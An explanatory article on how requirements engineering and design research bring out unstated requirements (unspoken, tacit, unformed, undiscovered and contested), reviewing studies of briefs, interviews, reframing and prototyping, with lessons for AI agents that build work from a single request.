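# How design processes bring out unstated requirements, and what AI agents can learn from them

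## Unstated requirements and the steps that bring them out

An unstated requirement is a condition that finished work must meet even though the request does not mention it. For example, a client may receive what they asked for and discover that it lacks a feature nobody wrote down. Two fields study how people discover such requirements. Requirements engineering, a branch of software and systems engineering, deals with finding out what a system is for. Design research studies how architects, engineers and other designers think and work. The question has become more pressing with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can turn one typed request into a working website, whereas a human contractor would usually ask questions, show sketches and attend a meeting or two first.

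### Why a request leaves things out

In *Requirements Engineering*, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook describe the field's task as discovering a system's purpose by identifying its stakeholders and their needs, then writing those needs down in a form that others can analyse and build from. A stakeholder is anyone who commissions, uses, maintains or is affected by the work. Requirements engineers call the discovery part "elicitation", which means finding out what people want from the work, including what they have not said. According to the paper, they prefer that word to "capture" because "capture" suggests that the requirements already exist and can be collected by asking the right questions.

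The most general argument for this view came from city planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that nobody can fully state certain problems, which they called "wicked", before starting to solve them. The statement of a "tame" problem, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, contains everything the solver needs. One of their examples of a wicked problem was poverty. A planner who takes poverty to mean low income has to ask what causes low income, and each possible answer, such as a weak regional economy or a lack of skills, points to a remedy and raises more questions. The planner would have to think of every possible remedy before they could list every relevant fact.

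A booking website is a far milder case than the planning problems Rittel and Webber described. They held that planners get no trial runs, since nobody can build a motorway just to see whether it works. Most commissioned work does allow trial runs, but the questions still depend on the solution proposed. A business owner, for example, has no view on refund rules until somebody proposes online payment.

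Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made a similar case about software in 1986. He argued that deciding precisely what to build is the hardest single part of building a software system, and that mistakes there do the most damage and are the hardest to fix later. Clients usually do not know which questions they will have to answer. Even a request to make the new system work like the old paper one is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. Few people can also picture from a description how software will act and change as they use it. Brooks further argued that a client, even with an engineer's help, cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly before building and trying some versions of it. If so, the usual way of buying software, in which the client writes a specification, collects bids and waits for delivery, starts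 from a false assumption.

Brooks supported this emphasis with arithmetic. A project's total time is the sum of the time spent on each task, which is how often the task occurs multiplied by how long it takes. If working out what a program should do takes six days and writing the code takes four, a tool that made coding instantaneous would still leave six days of work. Proving the code correct would not remove that work either, because a proof shows only that the program matches its specification. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) see software development moving towards this situation, with engineers putting more of their effort into expressing requirements and checking results against them as agents reduce the effort of implementation.

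Brooks argued from experience. Design research adds observations of designers at work, many of them thinking aloud as they carry out a set task. *Design Cognition* (Cross, 2001), a review of three decades of this research, reports that clients often define a problem only loosely and that everyone involved may expect the goals to change. In one of these studies, Ullman and colleagues observed mechanical engineers in 1988 and found that only some constraints came with the problem. The engineers introduced others from their own knowledge of the field and derived the rest while exploring a particular solution. The client could hardly have included that last group in the request, because those constraints arose from an idea the client had not yet seen.

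Thomas and Carroll, in a 1979 study that Cross also reviews, found that designers change goals and constraints even in problems they could have treated as well defined. Designers may do this because they have learned to distrust briefs, or simply because they enjoy reopening questions that the client considers settled. Cross also warns that many of the results come from studies of one or a few designers, and that other researchers have seldom repeated these studies. So there is a good argument that requests are incomplete, and designers plainly behave as if they are, but none of this shows how much a typical request leaves out.

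### Five kinds of unstated requirement

In an invented example, the owner of a physiotherapy clinic asks a developer for a website where patients can book appointments. The developer could be a person, a firm or an AI agent. The request omits at least five things that matter to the result, each for a different reason.

When someone phones in the morning with acute back pain, the receptionists fit that patient in between two booked slots. A site that fills the day with back-to-back appointments would leave no room for these patients. The owner knows this but thinks it too obvious to mention. Leaving room for them is an *unspoken requirement*, one that the client knows and could state but leaves out. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, give a real example. An art historian wanted software for attributing paintings to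 artists and did not mention that many of the relevant photographs existed only on paper. The analyst (the person gathering the requirements) found this out by asking whether the image files were .jpg or .tiff.

The owner also wants the page to feel calm. When asked what that means, the owner says "clean" and "professional", words that fit thousands of websites. But if shown three pages, the owner would pick the right one at once. This is a *tacit requirement*, one the client can recognise in an example but cannot describe.

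Should patients be able to choose their therapist? The owner has never thought about it. The receptionists have always assigned whoever was free, and the question comes up only when someone lays out a booking form and has to decide whether it needs a menu of names. An *unformed preference* is a choice that the client has not yet made and will make only when faced with the options. (Whether the owner then discovers a preference or creates one is a matter of dispute.)

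The fourth gap is that the clinic's old records count missed appointments as attended, and nobody at the clinic knows this. If the new site uses past attendance to decide who gets a reminder, it will pass over the patients who tend to miss appointments. Correcting those records is therefore an *undiscovered requirement*, one that nobody in the conversation knows about but that records, code or use would reveal. Ferrari and colleagues describe a client who wanted a smart elevator system and discussed its functions and safety at length with the analyst. Neither of them mentioned certification, because neither knew about it at the time.

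Finally, the owner wants patients to pay in advance, but the receptionists, who take the angry phone calls, want patients to be able to cancel for free. This is a *contested requirement*, meaning that the people affected want different things. A clinic can take payment and refund it later, so the two wishes do not directly conflict, and the disagreement may stay hidden until somebody has to write the refund rule.

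A requirement can move from one kind to another. For example, once the owner decides that patients may choose their therapist, a therapist worried about getting too few appointments may object, which turns the owner's previously unformed preference into a contested requirement.

### Where the division comes from

The division into five is this reference's own. It draws mainly on Sutcliffe and Sawyer's 2013 survey, *Requirements Elicitation*, which sorted requirements by who knows what. Ferrari and colleagues define the four classes as follows. A known known is relevant information that the client has successfully passed to the analyst. A known unknown is something the client has not expressed, but which the analyst knows or suspects the client could supply. An unknown known is information that the client holds and the analyst has no idea exists. An unknown unknown is unknown to both.

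This scheme helps an analyst plan an interview because it separates the gaps they can ask about directly from those that need another approach. It does less to explain why the client stayed silent. *Unknown knowns* (2011), a conference panel outline, gives four possible reasons. Clients may withhold knowledge deliberately because they see some advantage in doing so. They may withhold it by accident because they don't realise its value. They may try to share it but fail to find the words, or they may not realise they have it. The squeezed-in patients are an example of the second reason and the calm page is an example of the third, and the boundary between unspoken and tacit requirements lies between those two reasons.

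Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, supply the underlying theory. People leave things unsaid all the time, and it saves them a great deal of tedium, but it works only if they share an understanding of whatever they leave out. A developer who had once worked on the clinic's front desk would need no telling about urgent patients. Gervasi and colleagues also built a small logical vocabulary for the ways in which sharing can fail, and Ferrari and colleagues use it to define tacit knowledge. Let K be the whole of what the client has in mind and k the part that comes out in speech. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the definition amounts to this:

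tacit(K) = relevant(K) ∧ accessible(client, K) ∧ ¬expressible(client, K) ∧ articulated(client, k) ∧ ¬accessible(analyst, K)

For the clinic, K is the calm that the owner has in mind and k is the word "clean". The calm matters to the project and the owner has access to it, but cannot put it into words properly or in full. The owner articulates "clean", and the developer cannot recover the rest from that word. For the urgent patients, the third term changes. The owner could express the rule but does not, so a direct question would be enough.

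Requirements engineers often use "tacit knowledge" for anything that a client knows but fails to pass on, whatever the reason, so the term covers both the urgent patients and the calm page. "Tacit requirement" has the narrower sense given above. Writers usually support this narrower sense with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we know more than we can tell", but Zappavigna (2007) argued in a doctoral thesis that this underrates language. On that account, people do articulate such knowledge, through grammatical patterns they are not aware of using, and an interviewer who attends to the grammar can unpack it. If Zappavigna is right, "cannot describe" means "cannot describe without skilled help", and whether a requirement is tacit or merely unspoken depends partly on who is asking.

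Two of the five kinds, unformed preferences and contested requirements, do not fit properly into the four classes. An unformed preference would count as an unknown unknown, like the faulty attendance records, because neither the client nor the analyst knows it. But unlike the records problem, it can't be found by searching the files, because the owner has not yet made the decision. Contested requirements do not fit because the classes describe what passes between one client and one analyst, whereas a conflict involves the wishes of at least two people. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook are a better source on such conflicts because they treat stakeholders as numerous and scattered, with goals that may vary and conflict.

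### The steps and what each might reach

A *brief* is the client's opening statement of what they want. It contains only what the client knows, can put into words and thinks worth mentioning. Discussing the brief can bring out unstated requirements. For example, a developer who asks what happens when somebody phones in pain will hear about the squeezed-in appointments. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026) caution in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* that these conversations can seem to go well and still miss important requirements.

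A *draft* is any unfinished version that someone shows to get a response, such as a sketch, a prototype or an outline. It suits tacit requirements because it gives the owner something to recognise. It also makes the owner form preferences they didn't yet have, because a draft has to settle details such as whether a booking form includes a menu of therapists.

Experts disagree about how well drafts bring out unstated requirements. Brooks considered prototypes one of the few promising ways to tackle the real difficulty of software. Sutcliffe and Sawyer rated the standard techniques for each class of requirement. They gave prototypes only "limited potential" for both unknown knowns and unknown unknowns, and put more hope in open-ended interview questions. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they group together requirements that a draft would probably bring out to very different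 degrees. A mock-up of the booking page may never prompt the owner to mention urgent patients, but the owner can tell within seconds whether it feels calm. Elsewhere in the survey, Sutcliffe and Sawyer say that prototypes reduce ambiguity by grounding the conversation, which fits the example of calm.

*Critique* is a response to a draft that identifies what is wrong or right with it and, ideally, why. It might turn a tacit requirement into a stated one. For example, if a reviewer calls a page "too busy for someone in pain" rather than just "too busy", the developer can also apply that requirement to the confirmation email and the cancellation form.

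A *stakeholder meeting* brings together people who may want different things from the work. It is the obvious way to bring out contested requirements, provided the receptionists are invited and feel free to contradict their employer. It may also bring out unspoken ones, because the receptionists know things about the working day that the owner has forgotten. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook describe group techniques as a way both to reach agreement among stakeholders and to understand their needs more fully.

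None of these steps reliably uncovers the faulty attendance records. Someone has to open the files, or run the new site on real data and notice that the numbers look wrong. Programmers have often made such discoveries while writing code. Breaux and Singhal give the example of a developer who connects an audio library and finds that it imposes sampling and encoding constraints absent from the original requirements. When an agent writes the code, the agent encounters the constraints instead, and the developer may never learn that there was a choice to make.

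*One-shot generation* means producing a finished result from a single request, with no further exchange. The result still settles every open question, such as whether the clinic's site offers a choice of therapist or charges in advance. Many of the guesses may be good, because a language model has absorbed a great deal about how clinics and booking systems usually work. *ReqBrain* (Habib, Graziotin and Wagner, 2025) distinguishes elicitation, which extracts requirements that people have not expressed, from generation, which creates requirements without first confirming that they match what stakeholders need. Asked for requirements for a car's anti-lock brakes, the paper's model proposed that the system respond to wheel spin within 50 milliseconds. That figure is specific and plausible, but an engineer would still have to find out whether it is right for the car. The clinic's owner would likewise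 have to check the choices made in the finished website. If the owner objects to something and the system revises the page, the site has served as a draft and the process is no longer one-shot.

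## The brief and the conversation around it

Designers usually try to get a fuller brief than "a website where patients can book appointments." For *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 designers and architects at ten small companies. Items such as the budget and the timeline come up in every project, and the rest depend on the client and the trade. The brief defines what the designer will make but not how, and it serves as a kind of contract. Extra detail does not always help. Koronis and colleagues, whose work the paper reviews, found that figures such as a price range or a size help designers produce something appropriate, but that a client who wants something new should leave out pictures of existing products.

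Clients differ widely in what they supply. One graphic designer described clients who offer "complete creative freedom" and only half mean it. The paper takes its title from an architect's estimate of what a misunderstanding costs.

### What clients leave out

Clients may ask for a solution and leave out the problem behind it, just as they also leave out what seems obvious or what they have no words for. In Ferrari and colleagues' interviews for a study of ambiguity, one customer wanted a system that showed the time until the next bus and the bus's location. The analyst couldn't see why the location mattered if the screen already showed the waiting time. The customer explained that a bus can be late because it is far away or because it is stuck in traffic, and that in traffic it might be better to walk to another street and travel some other way. An analyst who had just added a map would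 have met the request without learning why the customer wanted it.

These reasons do not tell an analyst which gaps to expect. Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2014), in *What stakeholders will or will not say*, tried to predict them by topic. They interviewed requirements engineers to identify topics that an elicitation interview might cover, and then surveyed business people on how likely they would be to raise each one unprompted. They also asked students about requirements for social network websites. From the answers Burnay and colleagues drew a diagram, the Elicitation Topic Map, which shows an engineer where to prepare questions. Burnay and Snoeck (2017), in *Trust in Requirements Elicitation*, list the two ends of the ranking of 30 topics:

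| Most readily volunteered | Most often left unsaid |
|---|---|
| Why the new system is needed | The users' rank in the hierarchy |
| The company's financial and IT strategy | Relationships between users |
| Who will use the system | Best practices in the business |
| The company's departments and teams | Laws and standards that apply |
| Where people need access to the system | How the company will measure the system's success |
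| The company's history | Specific facts about its customers |

The clinic's owner would probably explain why the clinic needs online booking, but might not think to mention that privacy law covers patients' records, or that the main measure of the site's success is whether the clinic gets fewer phone calls. The ranking is based on what people thought they would say, which may differ from what they say in an interview.

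Clients could be leaving some things out deliberately. Burnay and Snoeck asked 22 stakeholders at two Belgian organisations how much they would need to trust an analyst before discussing each of these twelve topics, on a scale from −3 (total mistrust) to +3 (total trust). The average was −0.11, which suggests that most would discuss almost any topic with almost any analyst. Financial and IT strategy required more trust than most topics, yet it is among those that people volunteer most readily. The sample is tiny and the questions were hypothetical, but it seems more likely that clients don't think of these topics than that they hide them.

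A prepared list of questions helps less when the client has no answer yet. A practitioner quoted in *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, complained of spending too much time on elicitation because stakeholders did not know exactly what they needed or what was important.

### How a puzzling remark leads to a requirement

Ferrari and colleagues came to see ambiguity as useful in conversation, though engineers usually regard it as a fault, and in a finished requirements document it is one. One analyst, the paper's first author, held 34 loosely structured interviews with 18 people who each brought ideas for new software. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine and property valuation, and seven were software engineers. The analyst noted every remark that seemed ambiguous, 232 in all.

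In the paper's model, an analyst gives a remark a meaning and then checks whether that meaning is acceptable. The analyst compares it with the system's goals, the requirements mentioned so far, what the analyst knows about the client's field, and the rough design already forming in the analyst's head. The analyst is puzzled when no meaning comes to mind, when several fit, or when the only one available clashes with something on that list.

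Suppose the clinic's owner says, "Let patients book whatever is free, but don't let the mornings fill up."

1. The developer gives the remark a meaning, which is that some morning slots must stay empty.
2. The developer compares this with the goals. The site is supposed to fill the diary, so an empty slot looks like a failure.
3. Instead of nodding, the developer asks what goes wrong when a morning is full.
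4. The owner explains that people phone in with acute back pain and the receptionists need somewhere to put them.
5. The developer proposes a rule: the site will hold back two gaps each morning that only the receptionists can fill. The owner agrees, but wants any unused gap released at eleven.

The owner's remark about mornings came from knowing about urgent patients, though the owner did not intend to describe them. The remark gave the developer something to ask about.

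The method fails when a wrong meaning happens to fit. If the developer assumes that the owner wants to spare the therapists a tiring morning, the developer sees no conflict and doesn't ask. The site then caps morning bookings at ten, and the gaps may all fall at times when nobody phones. In one interview, a customer wanted an automatic baby swing whose movement "can change". The analyst took this to mean its speed and moved on. The mistake came out only later, when the customer described sequences of movements in different directions. Such late discoveries made up 7% of the ambiguities in the interviews with experts from other fields and 1% in those with software engineers. These figures exclude misunderstandings that nobody noticed.

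By the paper's classification, 96% of the experts' ambiguous remarks and 91% of the software engineers' led to something the analyst had not known. The experts' remarks mostly revealed knowledge about their field, while the engineers' mostly revealed requirements. Ferrari and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a rigorous test, since they developed the categories while sorting the remarks. The study also had no comparison group of analysts who let ambiguities pass. The figures suggest that puzzling remarks are worth following up, but they are little help in estimating how much unstated knowledge never causes puzzlement.

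Many interviewers do let ambiguities pass. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025), which tests whether a language model can suggest better questions, lists common interviewing mistakes from earlier research, including leaving unclear or contradictory statements unresolved, asking questions too generic to reveal much, and asking the client for solutions. In the study by Singhal and colleagues, student interviewers with an hour's training and no AI support averaged only 1.15 follow-up questions per topic, so they could easily miss an odd remark about mornings.

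### Changing the problem with the client

A customer's answer to a clarifying question sometimes changes the whole project. One customer in the ambiguity study, a physician, wanted software that would suggest a likely disease from a patient's symptoms. Its stated purpose was to stop general practitioners from sending patients to a dermatologist unnecessarily. Asked for typical cases, the physician described doctors who had prescribed an antihistamine when the patient needed an antibiotic. The analyst pointed out that this was a wrong diagnosis and had little to do with unnecessary referrals. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician said that the main objective was to help general practitioners recognise when a condition could be severe. The two purposes could require opposite advice in doubtful cases. A tool for reducing referrals should reassure the doctor, whereas a tool for catching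 severe disease should often recommend a referral.

Designers call this kind of change "reframing", and Bec Paton and Kees Dorst examined it in client briefings in *Briefing and Reframing* (2011). The designer often has to show the client a new version of the problem. One industrial designer told Paludan and colleagues that he wrote the brief partly to check that the client had the same project in mind. Clients may be able to tell that a brief is wrong even if they can't write a good one themselves.

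The clinic's owner wants patients to pay in advance. If the developer asks why, the owner may say that too many patients miss their appointments. Reminders might then solve the problem without advance payment, and the receptionists wouldn't have to argue about refunds. But the owner may also need the money earlier, in which case reminders alone wouldn't be enough. A reframing is a guess about what the client wants, so the client has to be free to reject it.

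Designers also have their own interests. Paludan and colleagues cite advice from Lee and colleagues that designers should control what they ask for, for example by asking about mood and tone instead of examples of a look the client likes. This keeps the designer's options open, which supposedly benefits both sides. It also loses some information, because a client who can't describe "calm" might have been able to point to an example of it.

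### How much of the result comes from the client

If analysts propose rules and reframe problems, some of what they write down will be their own ideas. *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath, 2022) tried to measure how much. A researcher played the manager of a summer camp who wanted new software, and prepared by studying about 50 user stories, which are one-sentence requirements written from a user's point of view. In one, an administrator wants to add campers to the system to keep track of them. Graduate students who had not seen the stories each interviewed this customer twice for 15 minutes, two weeks apart. Between the interviews they analysed what they had heard, and some made mock-ups to show the customer. Each then wrote 50 to 60 user stories.

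The researchers compared the work of 30 students with the original list. On average, 30% to 38% of a student's stories contained something already on the list, 54% to 62% added new content to a topic it covered, and 12% to 20% introduced a new topic. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a story could fit more than one category. Sixteen of the students added requirements about security or privacy, which the original list did not cover. Camp workers were the users in 9% of the original stories and 27% of the students' stories, although no student had spoken to a camp worker.

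Ferrari and colleagues conclude that analysts and customers create requirements together. That seems right as a description of where the documents came from, but it does not show that the additions were good. Nobody later asked the customer which additions to keep. Many students wrote stories for the campers themselves, some of whom would be too young to own a phone. The target of 50 to 60 stories may also have encouraged padding. The percentages describe the students' lists, so they do not measure how many of the customer's original ideas the students left out.

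In a second stage, the students looked through at least five related apps and their reviews, and added about 20 stories for a version of the product with a wider market. Between 28% and 42% of these were on topics the same student had not covered before, such as maps, payment options and personalisation. Developers can easily find questions to ask by looking at similar products. A developer who looks at other clinics' booking sites will soon notice that some let patients choose a therapist. Before laying out a form, the developer can ask the owner to decide whether this clinic should do the same.

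### Writing a brief for an AI

An AI agent that starts work as soon as it receives a request leaves no time for these conversations, so its user has to put more into the brief. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*. The team recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, Google DeepMind, all experienced users of AI agents. Each chose a project that would take a few months, such as a gesture-driven musical instrument or a major home renovation. They then had 20 minutes to write a specification (in effect, a long brief) for a new human colleague and another 20 to write one for an AI, in an order that varied between participants.

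Both versions covered why the project mattered, what would count as success, milestones and arrangements for checking in, and often a dream outcome and some open questions. But the AI's version averaged 346 words, about twice the colleague's 175. Participants gave the colleague a direction and left the route open, which is the "compass" of the title, while they gave the AI "railway tracks" to follow. All 16 participants prescribed particular outputs for the AI, such as a score from 0 to 100 for the novelty of a research idea. Half named the sources it should use, and many wrote rules for when it must stop and report.

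The participants attributed the difference to what they expected from each reader. The one planning the renovation gave the AI a list of places to look, including the city's planning department, but would not give a person that list because anyone worth hiring would already know to go there. Another feared that an AI told to "use a database" would choose one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple.

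Longer instructions can help with unspoken requirements. Someone who expects a literal reader will write down what a colleague could take for granted, and the clinic's owner might well remember the urgent patients while describing how a morning works. The other kinds of unstated requirement are harder to capture by writing more. Another paragraph about "clean" and "professional" won't help the developer produce the calm page. The owner cannot give a rule for choosing therapists before deciding whether patients may choose at all, and cannot warn the AI about faulty attendance records that nobody has noticed. The instructions will also omit the receptionists' objections to advance payment unless someone asks them.

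Writers may not notice such gaps. In the interviews afterwards, participants said their specifications felt complete, but one also said that people often lack a clear picture of what they want at the start. Both can be true, because a specification feels complete to its writer when it contains everything they can think of.

The study sampled only sixteen early adopters at one technology company, and the time limit restricted how much they could write. Nobody carried out the specifications, so there is no evidence that the longer ones would have produced better work or that an AI needed them. The study records what people believed about AI when the leading models were Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. Petridis and colleagues expect the need for step-by-step instructions to shrink as systems get better at inferring intent, but an agent still could not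 infer what the owner has yet to decide.

Petridis and colleagues make three design proposals but did not build or test any of them. First, they suggest that the AI produce rough drafts before the full work, such as an outline to settle the scope or a single finished paragraph to settle the tone. For the clinic, the AI could finish one page so that the owner could judge whether it feels calm.

Their second proposal is a test run, in which the AI does a small version of the whole job so that the user can see how it works and where it gets stuck. An agent could run the clinic's reminders on a past week of appointments. A receptionist who saw that a patient known for missing appointments was getting no reminder would have reason to check the records.

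The third is for the AI and the user to agree in advance when the AI should check in, such as at a milestone or when it meets an ambiguity. Participants wanted this control without constant interruptions, so the AI would also prepare material that makes each decision easier. When the clinic's agent reaches the refund rule, it could draft one version with payment in advance and another with free cancellation, and ask the owner to go through both with the receptionists.

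## What people learn from drafts

A developer who shows the clinic's owner a draft depends less on what the owner can put into words. To answer "What should the page feel like?", the owner has to recall a suitable page and then describe it. Looking at a draft requires only recognition, which most people find easier than recall.

A draft also forces decisions that the brief left open. To draw a booking form from "Patients can book appointments", someone has to decide whether to ask for the reason for the visit, whether to show prices and how far ahead patients can book. Whoever makes the draft makes these decisions first, often without noticing. The owner can overrule them only after seeing that there was a choice. If the developer leaves out the menu of therapists, the owner may approve the form without ever considering whether to include one, whereas drawing the form both ways would show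 the owner the choice.

Choices that look harmless in a list can also conflict. Suppose the owner wants every patient seen within two days, and also likes the idea of letting patients choose their therapist. A mock-up of an ordinary week might show that the most popular therapist has nothing free until the Thursday after next. The owner could have worked this out from a written description, but probably wouldn't have. *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints* (Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer, 2009) cites work by Larkin and Simon on how a diagram and a text can contain the same information but take very different amounts of effort to use.

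### Look, function and role

Designers use the word "prototype" for anything from a cardboard model to a nearly finished program. Sorting prototypes by the question they help to answer is useful, since it is hard to tell what that question is from their material or polish.

Some prototypes test look and feel. For the clinic, this could be a coloured picture of the booking page with no working buttons. Others test function, or whether and how the product can work. A developer might write a script that puts test bookings into the clinic's existing diary software, with no page for patients. A third group tests the role the product would play in someone's life. A comic strip could show a patient waking at three in the morning with a bad back, booking from bed and turning up at nine.

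These drafts would bring out different requirements. The owner can't tell from the script whether the page is calm. The comic strip might prompt someone to say that a patient in that much pain would phone, but the coloured picture probably wouldn't. An owner who sees a polished picture may assume that the site is almost ready, and one who doesn't know what the comic strip is for may comment on the drawing. The developer therefore has to explain which question each draft is meant to answer.

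### What designers learn from their own sketches

Designers also draw for themselves, long before a client sees anything. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön described this as a conversation with the situation, which "talks back". The designer draws something, notices consequences they did not intend, and responds to them with the next line.

Schön's best-known evidence is a recorded session at an architecture school. A student called Petra was designing a primary school and couldn't make the building fit its sloping site. She had already regrouped the classrooms into L-shapes. Her teacher, Quist, drew over her sketches, fitting these shapes into the slope so that they stepped down the hill. While drawing, he noticed that the changes of level could make nooks for the children. Nobody had asked for nooks, but the design now had a feature worth keeping. Schön thought that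 even experts need paper for this, because the moves and their consequences soon become too complicated to hold in the head.

The session vividly illustrates how a sketch can produce a requirement, but it is a single lesson with an unusually articulate teacher and no client present. It can't show how often such discoveries happen or whether the building's users would agree with them.

*Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001) draws on more systematic data. Nine industrial designers with five to 20 years of experience each had two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train while thinking aloud. They could ask for information sheets on topics such as materials, passengers' opinions and interviews with the client. Five design teachers later graded the results.

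Dorst and Cross used these sessions to examine a model by Maher and colleagues called "co-evolution", in which the designer develops the problem and the solution together. One idea, which all nine designers had, shows how it works:

1. The designer finds a pattern in the problem. Newspapers make up 40% of the contents of the bins, the cleaners complain about collecting them, and the railway is thinking about recycling.
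2. The pattern suggests part of a solution, which is to collect newspapers separately.
3. The designer develops this into something more definite, such as a rack on the side of the bin or at the end of the carriage.
4. The designer returns to the problem, which now includes sorting paper from other litter, and checks whether earlier ideas still fit.

All nine designers thought the idea was original, so a designer's feeling of having discovered something is a poor guide to whether other designers would have missed it.

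Another designer went further from the brief, which was about litter. The designer half-seriously considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, and only then remembered that the train already had a waste system, the toilets. The designer was shocked to learn that these emptied straight onto the tracks and decided to change that as well. After some sketching, the designer asked to discuss this wider assignment with the railway.

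Schön's account focuses on what a designer sees in a drawing, while Dorst and Cross follow changes in the designer's understanding of the task. The two accounts are compatible, but neither covers the client's response. In Dorst and Cross's study, the railway existed only on information sheets, so no client could say that the toilets were outside the designer's task. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that episodes of co-evolution occurred regularly in professional teams, often at the team leader's initiative, and were accompanied by expressions of uncertainty. *Problem–solution co-evolution research in the DRS conference community (2001-2025)*, a review of 16 conference papers, reports that researchers have since applied the term to cognitive, social and systemic processes. This broad use makes it harder to say what evidence would count against the model.

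*Solution driven versus problem driven design* (Kruger and Cross, 2006) offers little evidence on whether designers should start drawing as early as possible. It reanalysed the nine train sessions by counting how many of each designer's remarks went into activities such as gathering data, identifying constraints and generating solutions. It reports that designers who concentrated on solutions tended to score lower on overall quality and higher on creativity than those who concentrated on the problem. But each group had only three members, and the differences were small. The solution-focused designers averaged 4.6 out of ten for quality and 5.9 for creativity, compared with 5.2 and 5.1 for the problem-focused designers, while individual quality scores in these groups ranged from 3.4 to 7.0.

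### Experiments with prototypes

Barry Boehm, Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt published the classic comparison in 1984. Seven student teams at UCLA spent ten weeks building the same program, which estimated the cost of software projects. Four teams wrote specifications before they coded. The other three had to build and try out a prototype by the halfway point. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the average scores, out of ten:

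| What the experimenters scored | Teams that prototyped | Teams that specified |
|---|---|---|
| How easy the program was to learn | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| How easy it was to use | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| How useful its functions were | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| How well it resisted crashes and lost data | 3.9 | 5.1 |

The total scores were almost identical, but the prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and worked an average of 325 hours, compared with 584 for the specifying teams. Greater skill may explain some of the difference, since the prototyping teams' members averaged 53 months of programming experience and the specifying teams' members averaged 36. The experimenters also did the scoring.

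The study tested the teams' products. The teams took their formulas and tables from a book by Boehm and had no client whose wishes they needed to discover. The scores for ease of use fit the idea that people notice awkward screens once they have something to try, but nobody counted what the teams learned from their prototypes.

Mathiassen and colleagues repeated the task in 1990 with two teams that mixed both methods. These teams scored higher on all four measures, but they also had better tools and worked more hours. Berry and Wing (1984) suggest in *Specifying and Prototyping* that both methods succeed because a team that has written a specification or a prototype is thinking the problem through for the second time when it builds the final system. Making a second attempt may matter more than whether the first was a specification or a prototype.

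Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer tested the effect of repeated attempts directly, using an egg-drop exercise. They gave 28 students 25 minutes to design a container that would protect a raw egg from a fall, then 15 minutes to build the final version from fresh materials. Half the students had a carton of eggs and were encouraged to test every few minutes. The others had one egg, which they had to save for the end. The first group's containers protected the egg from drops of 6.1 feet on average, compared with 3.3 feet for the second group's.

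The students who tested learned things that no brief had mentioned. One realised that from greater heights the container would not fall straight down, so it also needed protection on its sides. This was what this report calls an undiscovered requirement, and it took a real fall to reveal it. But a failed test doesn't always show what went wrong. Another student kept adding parts around a wooden frame and never worked out that the frame itself could crack the egg. Here too, the study measured the quality of the result, and the remarks about learning came from interviews and observation.

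Dow, Glassco and colleagues later tested the timing of feedback in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (2010). Thirty-three people, none of them professional designers, made web advertisements for a design magazine. Each made five prototypes and a final version, with the same total time and amount of feedback. The serial group received comments after each prototype, while the parallel group made three prototypes before receiving any comments, then made two more.

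The parallel group's final advertisements drew 445 clicks per million showings, compared with 398 for the serial group's. The magazine's editors and advertising professionals rated them 24.4 out of 50 on average, compared with 21.7 for the serial group's. Independent raters also found the parallel group's prototypes more varied. A later engineering study, *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, also found that parallel prototyping led to better designs and wider exploration, although the participants seemed largely unaware of the benefit.

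The magazine's editors judged the finished advertisements but did not respond to the prototypes. Instead, the experimenter chose comments on the prototypes from a list of about 50 general statements on graphic design. The participants may have learned a good deal about layout, but they couldn't learn anything new about what this client wanted. A client could plausibly also learn more from comparing three drafts than from seeing one, but this experiment did not test that.

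*Requirements Elicitation Methods based on Interviews in Comparison* (Rueda, Panach and Distante, 2020) measured elicitation in 30 teams of up to six students. Each team interviewed an instructor playing the client for a hotel, flight or cruise system. Nine teams held unstructured interviews. Eleven used Joint Application Development, in which each member has a fixed role such as leader or scribe. The other ten drew paper screens, showed them to the client and corrected them between meetings. Each team then wrote down the requirements it had found.

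The prototyping teams listed the most requirements, and the difference between methods was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the count included entries the client had never wanted. Teams recovered an average of 65% of the client's actual list, and this share did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.17). Rueda and colleagues also say that paper prototypes elicited significantly more functional requirements (things the system should do), but their own test shows no evidence of a difference (p = 0.68). With so few teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage.

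The experiment also had a limitation that matters more for the clinic. The instructors had written the client's full list before the interviews began, so the teams were looking for requirements that the client already knew and could state but had not mentioned. This client had no half-formed wish for a calm page and no choice still to make about therapists, which are the kinds of things a draft should help with most. Sutcliffe and Sawyer's low rating of prototypes and Brooks's high one therefore both remain matters of judgement.

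### Fixation on the first example

The main risk of showing people a draft is that they may stop looking for anything else. David Jansson and Steven Smith called this "design fixation" in a 1991 paper. They gave engineering students design problems, such as a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them an example solution with deliberate flaws. Those who saw the example copied more of its features, including the flaws. In the cup problem, they copied features the instructions explicitly ruled out.

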